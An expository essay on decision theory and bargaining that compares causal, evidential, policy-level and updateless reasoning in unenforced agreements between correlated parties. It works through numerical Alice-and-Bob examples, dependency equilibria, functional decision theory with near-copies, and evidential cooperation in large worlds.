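# Evidential and policy-level reasoning in bargaining between parties whose decisions are correlated

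## Two ways to judge an agreement

Decision theory studies how a party should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies parties who can all gain by cooperating but must agree on the terms. Both apply to unenforced agreements in which any party that keeps its side does so because it takes its own conduct as evidence of what the other will do.

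Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses a simple exchange in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Suppose they have no contact, choose at the same time and will never deal with each other again. If both pay, each ends up $2 better off. If neither pays, nothing changes. If Alice alone pays, she loses $1 and Bob gains $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the outcome where both pay to the one where neither does.

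### What paying is worth

Two theories of expected utility give Alice opposite advice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write them in a common notation, where a is an act, o an outcome and u(o) its utility:

Causal decision theory: choose a to maximise Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

Evidential decision theory: choose a to maximise Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

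The expression do(a), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means fixing the act from outside, so that beliefs about whatever led up to the act stay the same. Alice's dollar has no effect on Bob's choice. If she thinks he will pay with probability p, a causal decision theorist values paying at 3p − 1 and refusing at 3p, so refusing is better by a dollar whatever the value of p.

An evidential decision theorist treats her own act as evidence of what the other party will do. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will pay with probability 0.8 if she pays and 0.3 if she refuses, because they tend to reason alike. Paying is then worth 3 × 0.8 − 1 = $1.40 and refusing is worth 3 × 0.3 = $0.90, so she pays.

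Everitt and colleagues trace the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory to a single term. Both theories average over a hidden state, which consists of facts that the party cannot observe and that may have shaped both its act and the outcome. An evidential reasoner weights each hidden state by its probability given the act, while a causal reasoner uses its probability before the act. Causal theorists argue that an act under a party's control should not change its beliefs about things the act does not affect. Evidential theorists reply that if an act is more likely under some hidden states than others, it is evidence about them, whatever the direction of causation.

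Each side has a favourite example. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it along with a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it expected the chooser to leave the thousand. Evidential reasoners leave the thousand and usually get the million. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so evidential decision theory advises against petting a kitten, although petting does not cause infection. Most people find that advice silly. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and in a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both the box and the thousand, while 21.3% favoured the box alone. In the exchange between Alice and Bob, a strict causal reasoner refuses, so an unenforced bargain has a chance only among parties who give weight to a non-causal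 link between their choices.

The size of that link is the influence, c, defined as the probability that the other party performs if I do, minus the probability that it performs if I do not. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* also expresses influence as a difference between two conditional probabilities (EDT is evidential decision theory). Influence in this sense is evidential and involves no signal from Alice to Bob. Because c describes Alice's beliefs, Bob's estimate of his influence on her may differ.

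To state a general test, let g be what a party receives if the other performs, and l what it gives up by performing. Let q₁ be the probability that the other performs if the party does, and q₀ the probability that the other performs if the party does not.

Taking part is worth q₁g − l.

Refusing is worth q₀g.

The difference is (q₁ − q₀)g − l, which is cg − l.

A party should therefore join when cg exceeds l. This is the participation test, and each party has to pass it by its own estimates. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, the influence c must be above one third. If c = 0.5, as Finnveden assumes, joining beats refusing by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If c = 0.3, joining is worse than refusing by $0.10.

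Alice's choice depends only on the difference between the probability that Bob pays when she pays and the probability that he pays when she refuses. If she puts these at 0.9 and 0.8, she should refuse, because paying costs her $1 and raises her probability of getting $3 by only 0.1, which is worth $0.30. The derivation also assumes that Bob's help is worth the same to Alice whether or not she helps him, and that a dollar is worth the same to her at every level of wealth.

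Much of the literature on such bargains concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that similar agents in distant parts of a large universe can gain by promoting each other's values. Treutlein (2023) formulates ECL as a bargaining problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL can guide what humans do, and sketches a model in which agents correlate far more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

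### From acts to policies

So far Alice has compared two acts in the light of everything she knows. Call this participation-level reasoning. If x stands for all her present information, she chooses a, which is either "take part" or "refuse", to maximise

V(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · u(o).

She could instead choose a policy, a complete rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe before she acts. If she will see one of two notices, she has four policies: pay on both, pay on neither, or pay on just one of them, which can be either. Policy-level reasoning picks the policy π that maximises

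W(π) = Σ P(o | π) · u(o).

The second formula omits x, so it describes an updateless reasoner, who judges policies by an earlier belief and does not condition on what it has learned since. A reasoner can also keep x in the formula and choose the best policy given what it knows now.

Suppose each dollar that one party pays gives the other either $3 or $1.50. The two rates were equally likely beforehand, and both parties have now learned from a public notice that today's rate is $1.50. Alice's influence is 0.5 at either rate. By participation-level reasoning, paying $1 leaves her $0.25 worse off than refusing (0.5 × $1.50 − $1 = −$0.25), so she refuses.

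Setting the notice aside and judging the same two acts by her earlier belief is enough to reverse her decision. The average payment was worth $2.25, so paying is better by 0.5 × 2.25 − 1 = $0.125, and she pays.

If Alice also evaluates policies instead of acts, the verdict can change back. Suppose Bob's conduct under each notice is correlated only with what Alice's rule prescribes under that same notice. Compared with never paying, "always pay" is then worth $0.125, and "pay only on the good notice" is worth half of $0.50, or $0.25. The second rule is the best of the four, and under it she refuses when the notice is poor, as she would under participation-level reasoning.

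The two methods lead to different decisions when Alice's conduct under one notice is evidence of Bob's conduct under the other. Suppose that Bob is more likely to pay only if Alice's rule is to pay on both notices. Paying on the good notice alone now costs her a dollar half the time, and Bob is no more likely to pay, so the policy is worth −$0.50. "Always pay" is still worth $0.125 and is now the best policy. When the notice is poor, a policy-level reasoner using her earlier beliefs pays, while a participation-level reasoner refuses because she considers only the actual day.

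### Three choices that often travel together

Moving from V to W changes both the option being evaluated and the beliefs used to evaluate it. The kind of dependence between option and outcome is a third, separate matter. Discussions often treat these three matters together. For example, the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory, updatelessness and superrationality as ways of taking acausal influence (influence without a causal path) into account. But they concern different questions, and a party can hold several of them at once.

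Take the option first. Everitt and colleagues define two evidential values for an agent that acts repeatedly, and in both of them the agent conditions on its whole history so far. One value takes the next act as evidence, the other takes the entire future policy. In their sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem, an agent may see a doctor before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, treats this as a sign of health and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such comfort from a meeting that has not happened, and goes. The beliefs and the kind of dependence are the same for both agents. (It is hard to admire the first agent's reasoning here, which ought to make one wary of assuming that policies are always the better thing to evaluate.)

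A party can also evaluate a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing acts or policies. Finnveden proposes one for unenforced bargains. Each actor looks for a joint plan that assigns acts to all the parties and leaves every party expecting to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing its own values alone. The actor then does its own part of the plan. Finnveden distinguishes the procedure from the plan it produces, because the plan may assign very different acts to Alice and Bob even though the choice to follow the procedure is much the same for both.

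As for beliefs, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes an updateful agent, which takes the best available act given everything it now knows, from an updateless agent, which takes the act that belongs to the best policy by some prior. An updateless agent in this sense must evaluate policies. The agent that Finnveden labels "updateless EDT" instead uses its prior to compare the acts of cooperating and defecting, and picks the better one. The difference can change what an agent does. In the example of the notices, the act that looked better by the prior was the opposite of the act that belonged to the best policy. Whether a party should ever set aside what it has learned is disputed, most sharply where chance decides who pays.

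The remaining choice is which kind of dependence to use. Some theorists use logical counterfactuals instead of conditional probability or causal intervention. If a deterministic program will in fact refuse, it is logically impossible for it to pay. The reasoner nevertheless supposes that the program returns "pay", and supposes the same everywhere that program runs. If Alice and Bob ran identical code, supposing that hers pays would mean supposing that his does too, with no appeal to evidence. Functional decision theory relies on this kind of dependence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two insights, and a party can accept one without accepting the other.

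Evaluating policies does not require evidential reasoning either. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based causal decision theory that does not condition on observations made at certain times. This is compatible with a result of Everitt and colleagues, who prove that in their model, evaluating a policy causally always yields the same predictions as evaluating the next act causally. The models differ in what a policy can affect. For Everitt and colleagues, intervening on a policy fixes a string of future acts and supplies no evidence about the hidden state. Barnett considers predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act, so the choice of policy affects what they do. Unless Bob predicts or simulates Alice, evaluating policies causally gives her no new reason to pay him.

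| Theory | Option evaluated | Beliefs | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Act | Current | Causal |
| Evidential decision theory | Act | Current | Conditional probability |
| Policy-evidential theory (Everitt and colleagues) | Policy | Current | Conditional probability |
| "Updateless EDT" (Finnveden) | Act | Prior | Conditional probability |
| Updateless EDT (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) | Policy | Prior | Conditional probability |
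| Policy-based causal theory (Barnett) | Policy | Sets some observations aside | Causal |

### Defaults and joint plans

The definition of influence compares Bob's conduct if Alice performs with his conduct if she does not, so it requires a default. The default is what each party does, and gets, if it takes no part in the agreement. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, the default is to do nothing. In more complex settings, Finnveden takes the default to be pursuing one's own values without regard to acausal reasons for cooperating, but concedes that this may be the wrong comparison, since a party could also look for a different scheme of cooperation that suits it better.

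Bargaining theorists call the default payoffs the disagreement point. In ordinary bargaining, these are what the parties get when talks fail. Treutlein points out that ECL involves no actual bargaining, so it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can for itself given what the others do. Another is a threat point, at which the parties choose their defaults to strengthen their bargaining positions.

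The choice matters even in the simplest exchange. Suppose each party could also destroy $2 of the other's money at no cost to itself, and does so by default. Performing now means paying the dollar and leaving the $2 alone. The cost l is still $1, but g rises to $5. At an influence of 0.25, Alice would reject the agreement under the peaceful default, where it loses her $0.25, and accept it under the hostile one, where it gains her $0.25. She would accept because her alternative is worse, even though the agreement itself is no better than before.

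Even with a default in place, many joint plans may pass the participation test. Suppose Alice still pays $1 and Bob pays some amount b, which triples on its way to her. With an influence of 0.5 on both sides, Alice gains if 1.5b exceeds 1, and Bob gains if b is below 1.5, so any payment between about $0.67 and $1.50 passes for both. If Bob pays $1, each expects to gain $0.50. If he pays $1.30, Alice expects to gain $0.95 and Bob $0.20. Both prefer either plan to the default, but Alice prefers the $1.30 plan and Bob prefers the $1 plan.

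Parties who cannot talk still have to choose the same plan, because each party's influence is always over the other's part in a particular plan. If Alice acts on the plan in which Bob sends $1.30, but Bob has settled on sending $0.80, her payment was not good evidence that he would send $1.30. Treutlein therefore uses bargaining theory even though the parties do not bargain, because a solution supported by plausible axioms could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people pick without communicating because they expect others to pick it.

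### When the two methods must agree

Participation-level and policy-level reasoning always give the same answer if the party makes only one decision, has learned nothing relevant beforehand, and has the same influence whether it considers the act or the policy. With one decision and no observations, a policy has a single entry, "pay" or "refuse", and the information x is empty, so current and prior beliefs are the same. If the outcome probabilities given the policy also equal those given the act, V and W are the same sum. Everitt and colleagues note that the two evidential theories in their framework likewise coincide for one-step decisions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the notices, Alice had learned something relevant, but in one version both methods still favored refusing.

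The condition on influence can matter even when a policy has only one entry, because a party may treat "I pay this dollar" and "I adopt the rule of joining agreements like this one" as different evidence about what the other party will do. Finnveden suggests that the choice to follow an abstract procedure is plausibly quite analogous across parties, because the argument for it doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation. If Alice puts her influence at 0.3 for the single act and 0.6 for the rule, she expects to lose $0.10 by the act and gain $0.80 by the rule, even though she has learned nothing new and has only one decision to make. She would need some reason to believe the higher figure. Finnveden leaves open whether following a rough, good-faith version of the procedure is evidence that others will follow more refined ones. If it is not, calling her payment a rule doesn't increase her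 influence over Bob.

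## An equal exchange between two similar parties

The influence a bargain needs depends on how much a party gains from being helped compared with what it gives up by helping. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two civilisations that see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again each send one person to play. A player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Each player therefore runs a 1% risk if both cooperate and a 2% risk if both defect. Defecting lowers a player's own risk by one percentage point, whatever the other player does.

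Here the gain g is two percentage points and the cost l is one, so by the participation test an evidential reasoner cooperates if c exceeds 0.5. *A Case for Cooperation* uses the traditional story of two prisoners, which has the same threshold. Each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and two if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves three. The other's silence therefore shortens a prisoner's sentence by two years, and his own silence lengthens it by one.

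Concern for the other player lowers the threshold. If a player values the other's survival at 0.3 of her own, she already counts 0.6 of a percentage point as a benefit of cooperating, so she needs an influence of only about 0.2. Alice and Bob have no concern for each other, so only influence can give them a reason to cooperate.

A single threshold for influence exists only if the other's help is worth the same whether or not one helps in return. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) uses a dilemma in which each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses 1 and a lone cooperator loses 10. If the other cooperates with probability 0.9 when I do and 0.5 when I don't, I lose 2.8 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so I should cooperate. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, my influence is larger, but I lose 5.2 by cooperating and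 4.6 by defecting, so I should defect. The chance of ending up as a lone cooperator matters as well as the influence, because a lone cooperator loses so much in this game.

### Where the influence comes from

A simple model gives c directly. Suppose Alice thinks that with probability r Bob runs the same decision procedure as she does, and so will make the same choice. Otherwise he acts independently and pays with probability q.

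If she pays, Bob pays with probability r + (1 − r)q.

If she refuses, Bob pays with probability (1 − r)q.

The difference is r, so c = r. Bob's generosity when he acts independently does not affect c, because Alice benefits from it whatever she does. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, she needs to be more than one-third confident that Bob runs her procedure, which is a high probability to assign to a stranger doing so.

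Treutlein uses a model of this kind for larger groups. Some agents run equivalent procedures, and everyone else acts independently of them. The possible gains from each kind of agent shrink as the probability that it belongs to the independent group rises. He doubts that full independence is realistic, because a cooperator might think the others are less likely to cooperate if she does. Suppose r is 0.4, and the remaining Bobs pay with probability 0.4 if Alice pays and 0.6 if she refuses. Her influence falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and she loses $0.16 by joining instead of gaining $0.20.

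### What a party already knows

Two choices can also be correlated because they have a common source. Suppose there is an equal chance that both parties have a hidden trait or that neither does. Each party pays with probability 0.9 if they have the trait and 0.1 if they don't. The two choices are independent conditional on whether the trait is present.

If Alice pays, she should think it 90% likely that both have the trait. Bob then pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she refuses, she should think this only 10% likely, and Bob pays with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Her influence is the difference, 0.64, so joining is worth 0.64 × $3 − $1 = $0.92.

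Now suppose a test shows that both have the trait. Bob pays with probability 0.9 whether Alice pays or refuses, so her influence is zero and joining costs her $1. The result is the same if the test shows that neither has it. In both cases, the test result screens off Alice's choice from Bob's. *A Case for Cooperation* describes the same structure with a causal diagram in which upbringing, values and other shared factors affect both prisoners' choices. The choices are dependent until somebody observes those factors, after which they may become independent.

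Partial knowledge weakens the influence by degrees:

| Alice's probability, before choosing, that both have the trait | Influence c | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | $0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | $0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | −$0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −$1.00 |

Alice may not need a test. If the trait works by making her feel inclined to pay, she can notice the inclination before she acts, and acting then gives her no further evidence of the trait. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and it is a common reason for expecting evidential and causal reasoners to act alike in practice. The defence is weaker when the common source is a way of reasoning, because Alice can't observe where her reasoning leads until she has finished it. She may still have seen other people reason through similar choices, and she would then already know much of what she could learn from her own.

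The example is also limited because the figures 0.9 and 0.1 describe how people with and without the trait behave on average. If everyone who tested positive reasoned as Alice does and refused, 0.9 would no longer be the right figure for Bob.

For the same reason, the influence in the survival game may be very small. Both players must decide how nice to be to an alien, so their choices probably have something in common, but each has already seen a good deal of how people behave in such dilemmas. An updateless reasoner doesn't condition on those observations, which is a reason to expect a much larger effective correlation between updateless reasoners.

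How much of the influence returns depends on how the parties choose their policies. Suppose people with the trait adopt the policy "always pay" with probability 0.9, people without it do so with probability 0.1, and anyone who doesn't adopt "always pay" adopts "never pay". By Alice's earlier beliefs, adopting "always pay" gives her an influence of 0.64 and is worth $0.92 more than "never pay". If she sticks to that evaluation, she pays even after a positive test, at a cost of $1 by her current beliefs.

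But if the trait produces only a passing impulse, which a policy overrides, then adopting "always pay" is no evidence that Alice has the trait, and so no evidence about Bob. The policy loses her a dollar even though she has conditioned on nothing. Conversely, if Alice and Bob choose their policies by the same line of argument, and neither knows its conclusion in advance, her choice of policy remains evidence about his even after both have seen the test. She then doesn't need to be updateless. Policy-level reasoning therefore restores influence only when the choice among policies has a shared source that the reasoner hasn't observed, or has observed and declines to condition on.

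### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

Assuming that everyone adopts a policy can easily overstate what adopting it achieves. At an influence of 0.3, joining the $1-for-$3 exchange is worth −$0.10 to Alice, although each party would be $2 better off if both joined. The $2 gain is relevant to somebody who can set one rule for both parties, but Alice can adopt a rule only for herself. If adopting the policy "join agreements like this one" has the same influence as paying, it is also worth −$0.10 to her.

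*A Case for Cooperation* includes a model in which this distinction disappears. Both prisoners settle on the same probability of cooperating, p, and then act on it separately. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, each expects to gain 3p − p = 2p dollars, so the best shared probability is 1. But if Alice already knew p, her act would tell her nothing more about Bob's, and she would be a dollar better off refusing. Cooperation comes out best because the model assumes that when Alice changes her p, Bob's changes by the same amount, so in effect she chooses for both of them.

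The best shared probability of paying isn't always 1, either. Suppose a lone payment gave the recipient $7 and lost the payer $1, while mutual payment left each party $2 better off. Both would then do best if each paid with probability 0.75, for an expected gain of $2.25 each.

Some philosophers reach the collective answer through the mirror principle, which holds that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. If Alice and Bob accept it, the only possible outcomes are that both pay or both refuse, and both prefer the first. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, accepts the conclusion but objects that mutual refusal also satisfies the principle, and that the principle comes with no theory of rationality to explain why the shared reasoning should end in cooperation. In the terms of the participation test, the principle assumes that c is 1.

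The economist John Roemer proposes a related idea, the Kantian equilibrium, in which players follow a quasi-moral norm of doing their part in what they would want everyone to do. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out in *Dependency Equilibria* that this changes the players' decision rule, and that it applies mainly to roughly symmetric games. If Alice accepts such a norm, she may pay at c = 0.3 or at c = 0. She would then pay because of the norm, since a policy of paying still has lower expected utility for her than refusing.

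### Mutual cooperation as an equilibrium

So far Alice has taken her influence as given and asked what to do. Game theorists also ask which combinations of acts and beliefs are in equilibrium, meaning that no player has a reason to act differently. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are independent, so the only one in the exchange between Alice and Bob is mutual refusal. Spohn's dependency equilibrium allows the beliefs to be correlated.

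Let p be a joint probability distribution over the acts of both players, and let u be Alice's utility. For her, p must satisfy the following condition for every act a that has positive probability and every alternative a′, where b ranges over Bob's acts:

Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

The same must hold for Bob with the roles exchanged. Robert Aumann's older concept of correlated equilibrium also allows the players' acts to be correlated, but it uses p(b | a) on both sides of the comparison, so a player who considers switching from a to a′ keeps the beliefs about the other player that went with a. In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the player changes those beliefs along with the act, as an evidential reasoner would. A dependency equilibrium can therefore include cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which a correlated equilibrium never does.

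Suppose both parties are certain to pay. The definition then needs Bob's probable conduct if Alice refuses, but her refusing has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Spohn gets round this with a limit. Let both pay with probability 1 − ε and both refuse with probability ε, where ε is small. If Alice pays, Bob pays, and she gets $2. If she refuses, he refuses, and she gets nothing. Paying is better however small ε becomes, and as it shrinks to zero the distribution approaches certain mutual payment. (Spohn's formal definition also requires some probability for the outcomes in which only one pays. Giving each of them ε² and adjusting the rest to match leaves the limits unchanged.)

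The correlation doesn't have to be so strong. If Bob is certain to pay when Alice pays, mutual payment is an equilibrium as long as he would pay with probability at most two-thirds if she refused. Her expected gain from refusing is then at most $3 × 2/3 = $2, which is what she gets by paying. This is the participation test again, which here requires c to be at least one-third.

Spohn's own example is a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. He finds a family of symmetric equilibria, one for each number x from 0 to 1. In the equilibria between x = 0 and x = 1, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the other player does and x/2 if she doesn't, so the influence is exactly one-half, the threshold for this game. The influence must equal the threshold because each player is willing to perform either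 act, which requires the two acts to be equally good. The expected payoff is 1 + x, rising from 1 at mutual defection to 2 at mutual cooperation.

Treutlein generalises a result of Spohn's to any number of players, who may be uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Treutlein proves that a joint plan assigning a definite act to each type of each player is a dependency equilibrium if every type expects to do at least as well under the plan as in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium (the version of Nash equilibrium for games with such uncertainty). Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

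The proof supports the plan with beliefs that assign almost all the probability to everyone following it and a vanishing remainder to the Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from the plan therefore expects the others to be playing their Nash strategies, and no act earns more than the Nash payoff against those strategies.

The theorem establishes that coherent beliefs exist under which nobody prefers to leave the plan, but not that any real parties hold such beliefs or have good grounds for them. Suppose Alice pays $1 and Bob pays $0.40, which triples to $1.20 before it reaches her. Both do better than if neither paid, so the plan is a dependency equilibrium. But with an influence of 0.5, Alice would expect 0.5 × $1.20 − $1 = −$0.40 from joining and should refuse. The proof instead uses beliefs under which Bob's payment depends entirely on hers. Treutlein also proves that if the players'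 acts are independent all the way to the limit, only Bayesian Nash equilibria remain, so the concept of dependency equilibrium doesn't itself establish any influence.

The theorem also assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about how everyone will act, given their types. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns their beliefs.

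The theorem also does not select a plan. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under Treutlein's definition, so mutual refusal qualifies as well as mutual payment. Spohn and colleagues describe a coordination game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. In one of its dependency equilibria, each player is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, and both expect nothing. Spohn and colleagues also prove a stronger folk theorem, in which a plan need only be as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, but they leave open how to choose among equilibria. There are usually many to choose from. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while the equations for dependency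 equilibria define a high-dimensional set.

The boundary of that set depends on how dependency equilibrium is defined. Portakal and Windisch allow the limit to pass through points that are not probability distributions, so in their prisoner's dilemma the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects count as equilibria. Spohn and colleagues prove that under their definition no player can expect less than she could guarantee herself, which excludes these outcomes. Both definitions include mutual cooperation.

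### The causal objection

Spohn concedes that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense". Alice and Bob choose at the same time, so neither choice can cause the other, and for each to depend on the other would seem to require a causal loop. He replies with Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. A choice is the effect of the chooser's beliefs and desires, which have causes of their own. Spohn and colleagues give the example of the two prisoners, who have had a long criminal career together and may have formed linked expectations well before the police separated them.

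This answers the charge of a loop, but not a causal decision theorist's more serious objection. If Alice treats her choice as an intervention, a common cause in the past makes no difference, and refusing is still a dollar better. Spohn and colleagues reply that her choice still results from her state of mind, so treating it as an intervention ignores a real dependence. Spohn also says that the players are free to maintain their entanglement or break it, and that they defect if they break it. A causal theorist will ask why Alice shouldn't break it and keep her dollar. An evidentialist will answer that if she does, Bob has probably done the same.

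*A Case for Cooperation* reports another objection, raised by economists, that this reasoning mixes up forming beliefs with making decisions. They say it resembles motivated reasoning, with a player persuading herself that the other will match her because that would suit her. The objection would be fair if Alice chose her estimate of c to get the answer she wanted. But she can estimate the two conditional probabilities before she looks at the payoffs. If they differ by only 0.1, she should refuse according to evidential reasoning, however much she would like both of them to pay.

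Her estimates can still be wrong. Two players who both believe in a link will both pay, so the outcome doesn't prove that the link existed. If Bob would have paid anyway, Alice could have refused and taken $3. Alice could get better evidence by looking at many pairs of similar people and checking whether one member pays more often when the other does. She should know no more about these pairs than she knows about herself and Bob.

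*A Case for Cooperation* also defends the approach by its results, since two players who reason this way end up better off than two who defect. A causal theorist can accept this but reply that anyone who defected against a cooperative partner would have done even better. The folk theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because its definition of equilibrium already uses conditional expected utility.

### Near-copies

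A common cause in the past can't explain every case. Treutlein notes that the parties to ECL have never interacted. Their choices depend on each other because their decision algorithms and situations are similar, which he suggests might count as a logical dependence or an abstract kind of common cause. If the dependence is logical, logical counterfactuals may seem like the natural way to handle it. Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on them and recommends cooperation between identical programs.

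*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this cooperation breaks down between near-copies. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will usually approximate it differently because they have different amounts of computing power or take different shortcuts. Each approximation is then a separate algorithm with its own output. Supposing that Alice's algorithm returns "pay" does not change what Bob's returns, so she should refuse if she reasons by logical counterfactuals. Under conditional probability the two outputs are still connected, because both algorithms approximate the same ideal, so the output of one is evidence about the output of the other.

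Suppose Alice thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend paying or refusing, and each party's approximation independently matches its recommendation with probability 0.9. Under conditional probability, her influence is 0.64, as in the hidden-trait case, and joining is worth 0.64 × 3 − 1 = $0.92. Under logical counterfactuals, her choice affects Bob's only if the two algorithms are exactly the same. If she gives that a probability of 1%, joining is worth 0.01 × 3 − 1 = −$0.97. As before, the advantage of conditional probability can disappear once Alice works out what the ideal theory recommends, because her own output may then give her no further evidence about Bob's.

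*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory, describes an agent who cooperates because the other player runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The essay objects that this passage does not explain why a close approximation should be enough.

Defenders of logical counterfactuals might answer that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The essay replies that the agents are still running different algorithms unless they also draw the line between easy and hard cases in the same place. Defenders might also answer that there is an obvious standard way to approximate the theory. That would help, but it would also raise the ordinary correlation, and so help evidential reasoners at least as much. Finally, an agent could act as if it were the ideal reasoner, whose decision is upstream of every approximation. The essay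 argues that two agents who do this each expect the other to cooperate, and both defect.

Using conditional probabilities doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two systems start from simple principles and refine them separately, their choices may end up only weakly correlated. An agent with little computing power may also fail to take the correlation into account. The essay concludes that anyone who wants an updateless theory that cooperates reliably with similar opponents should, other things being equal, prefer the evidential version. It doesn't claim that such cooperation proves a theory correct, because each theory succeeds by its own standard.

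One reader objected that the essay takes the rules for drawing logical diagrams too seriously. The reader saw a diagram as a practical model, in which an agent may represent two slightly different programs by a single node if that predicts their behaviour well. Alice could then suppose that both programs return "pay", and cooperate. But she would first have to decide that Bob's program is similar enough to hers to share a node, which is much the same judgement an evidential reasoner makes when she estimates c.

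## An unequal exchange whose terms must be settled

When Alice and Bob face the same choice, each can ask how likely the other is to do the same. Finnveden also considers an exchange in which "doing the same" has no clear meaning, because their options differ. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any sum and she receives exactly that amount. Each acts before seeing the other's choice, and each has an influence of 0.5 over the other.

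Bob has no obvious way to match Alice's payment. If he sent $1, he would pay as much as she did, but she would only break even. If he sent $5, she would receive as much as he did, but he would only break even. If he sent $3, each would finish $2 ahead. Any of these could count as "doing the same", so her payment alone is weak evidence that he will send a particular sum.

### What the two choices have in common

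Bob can't pay $1 to give somebody $5, but he can follow the same procedure as Alice for finding a fair joint plan. Finnveden counts following that procedure as an action in itself.

Suppose Bob sends an agreed $2.33 with probability 0.6 if Alice follows such a procedure and 0.1 if she doesn't, and that only half the people who pay in Alice's position are following the procedure, while the rest are just generous. Someone who knew only that Alice had paid would put the probability that Bob sends the money at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Her influence is then 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 if we consider only the payment, and she expects to lose $0.42 by paying. If we consider whether she follows the procedure, her influence is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and she expects to gain $0.17.

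Alice may use the higher figure for her influence only if she is following the procedure. But if she is, "I pay $1" leaves out her reason for paying, which she knows. Participation-level reasoning uses everything a party knows, so it should use the fuller description, "I pay $1 because the procedure recommends it". The two methods then agree, and Alice doesn't have to set aside any information to get the higher figure.

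The figure of 0.6 still needs support. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists differences between parties that might make their decisions less alike, such as unequal resources and unequal knowledge of each other's values. (MSR is an older name for ECL.) It argues that whether these differences matter depends on how abstractly the parties describe their decision.

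The description can also be too abstract. CLR gives the example of a rule to help other value systems considerably when one can do so at little sacrifice. Alice's payment fits that rule, since it turns $1 into $5. Bob's transfer does not, because every dollar Alice receives costs him a dollar. If both followed the rule, Alice would pay and might get nothing back.

A similar difficulty arises if both try to maximise a common total. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that collaborators should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. If a dollar counts equally whoever has it, Alice's payment increases the sum, but the amount Bob sends doesn't affect it. If Alice's dollars count for slightly more, Bob should send all he has.

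Treutlein also objects to setting the weights by a general rule, such as adjusting each party's utilities for how widely they vary. In one of his two-player games, that adjustment selects an outcome that gives one player 3 more than she would have had without a compromise and leaves the other worse off by 1, so the second player has no reason to take part.

### The procedure step by step

Finnveden's procedure builds in the requirement that everyone should expect to gain. Applied to this exchange, it runs as follows.

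1. Alice considers a joint plan, such as "Alice pays $1 and Bob sends $2.33".
2. She estimates how much more likely Bob is to do his part if she follows the procedure than if she simply pursues her own interests. She keeps the plan only if she expects to gain from it.
3. She makes the same check for Bob, using her best guess of the influence that he thinks he has over her.
4. Among the plans that pass for both, she looks for one that divides the gains fairly and that no other plan would improve on for both parties. It should also be an obvious plan to settle on, or one that still works if Bob's calculation comes out slightly differently.
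5. She does her own part of that plan.

Finnveden calls the procedure "the algorithm" and the joint plan "the policy". His "policy" assigns acts to both parties, whereas in policy-level reasoning a policy is one party's rule. Alice's influence comes from following the algorithm, and the policy determines the gains and losses.

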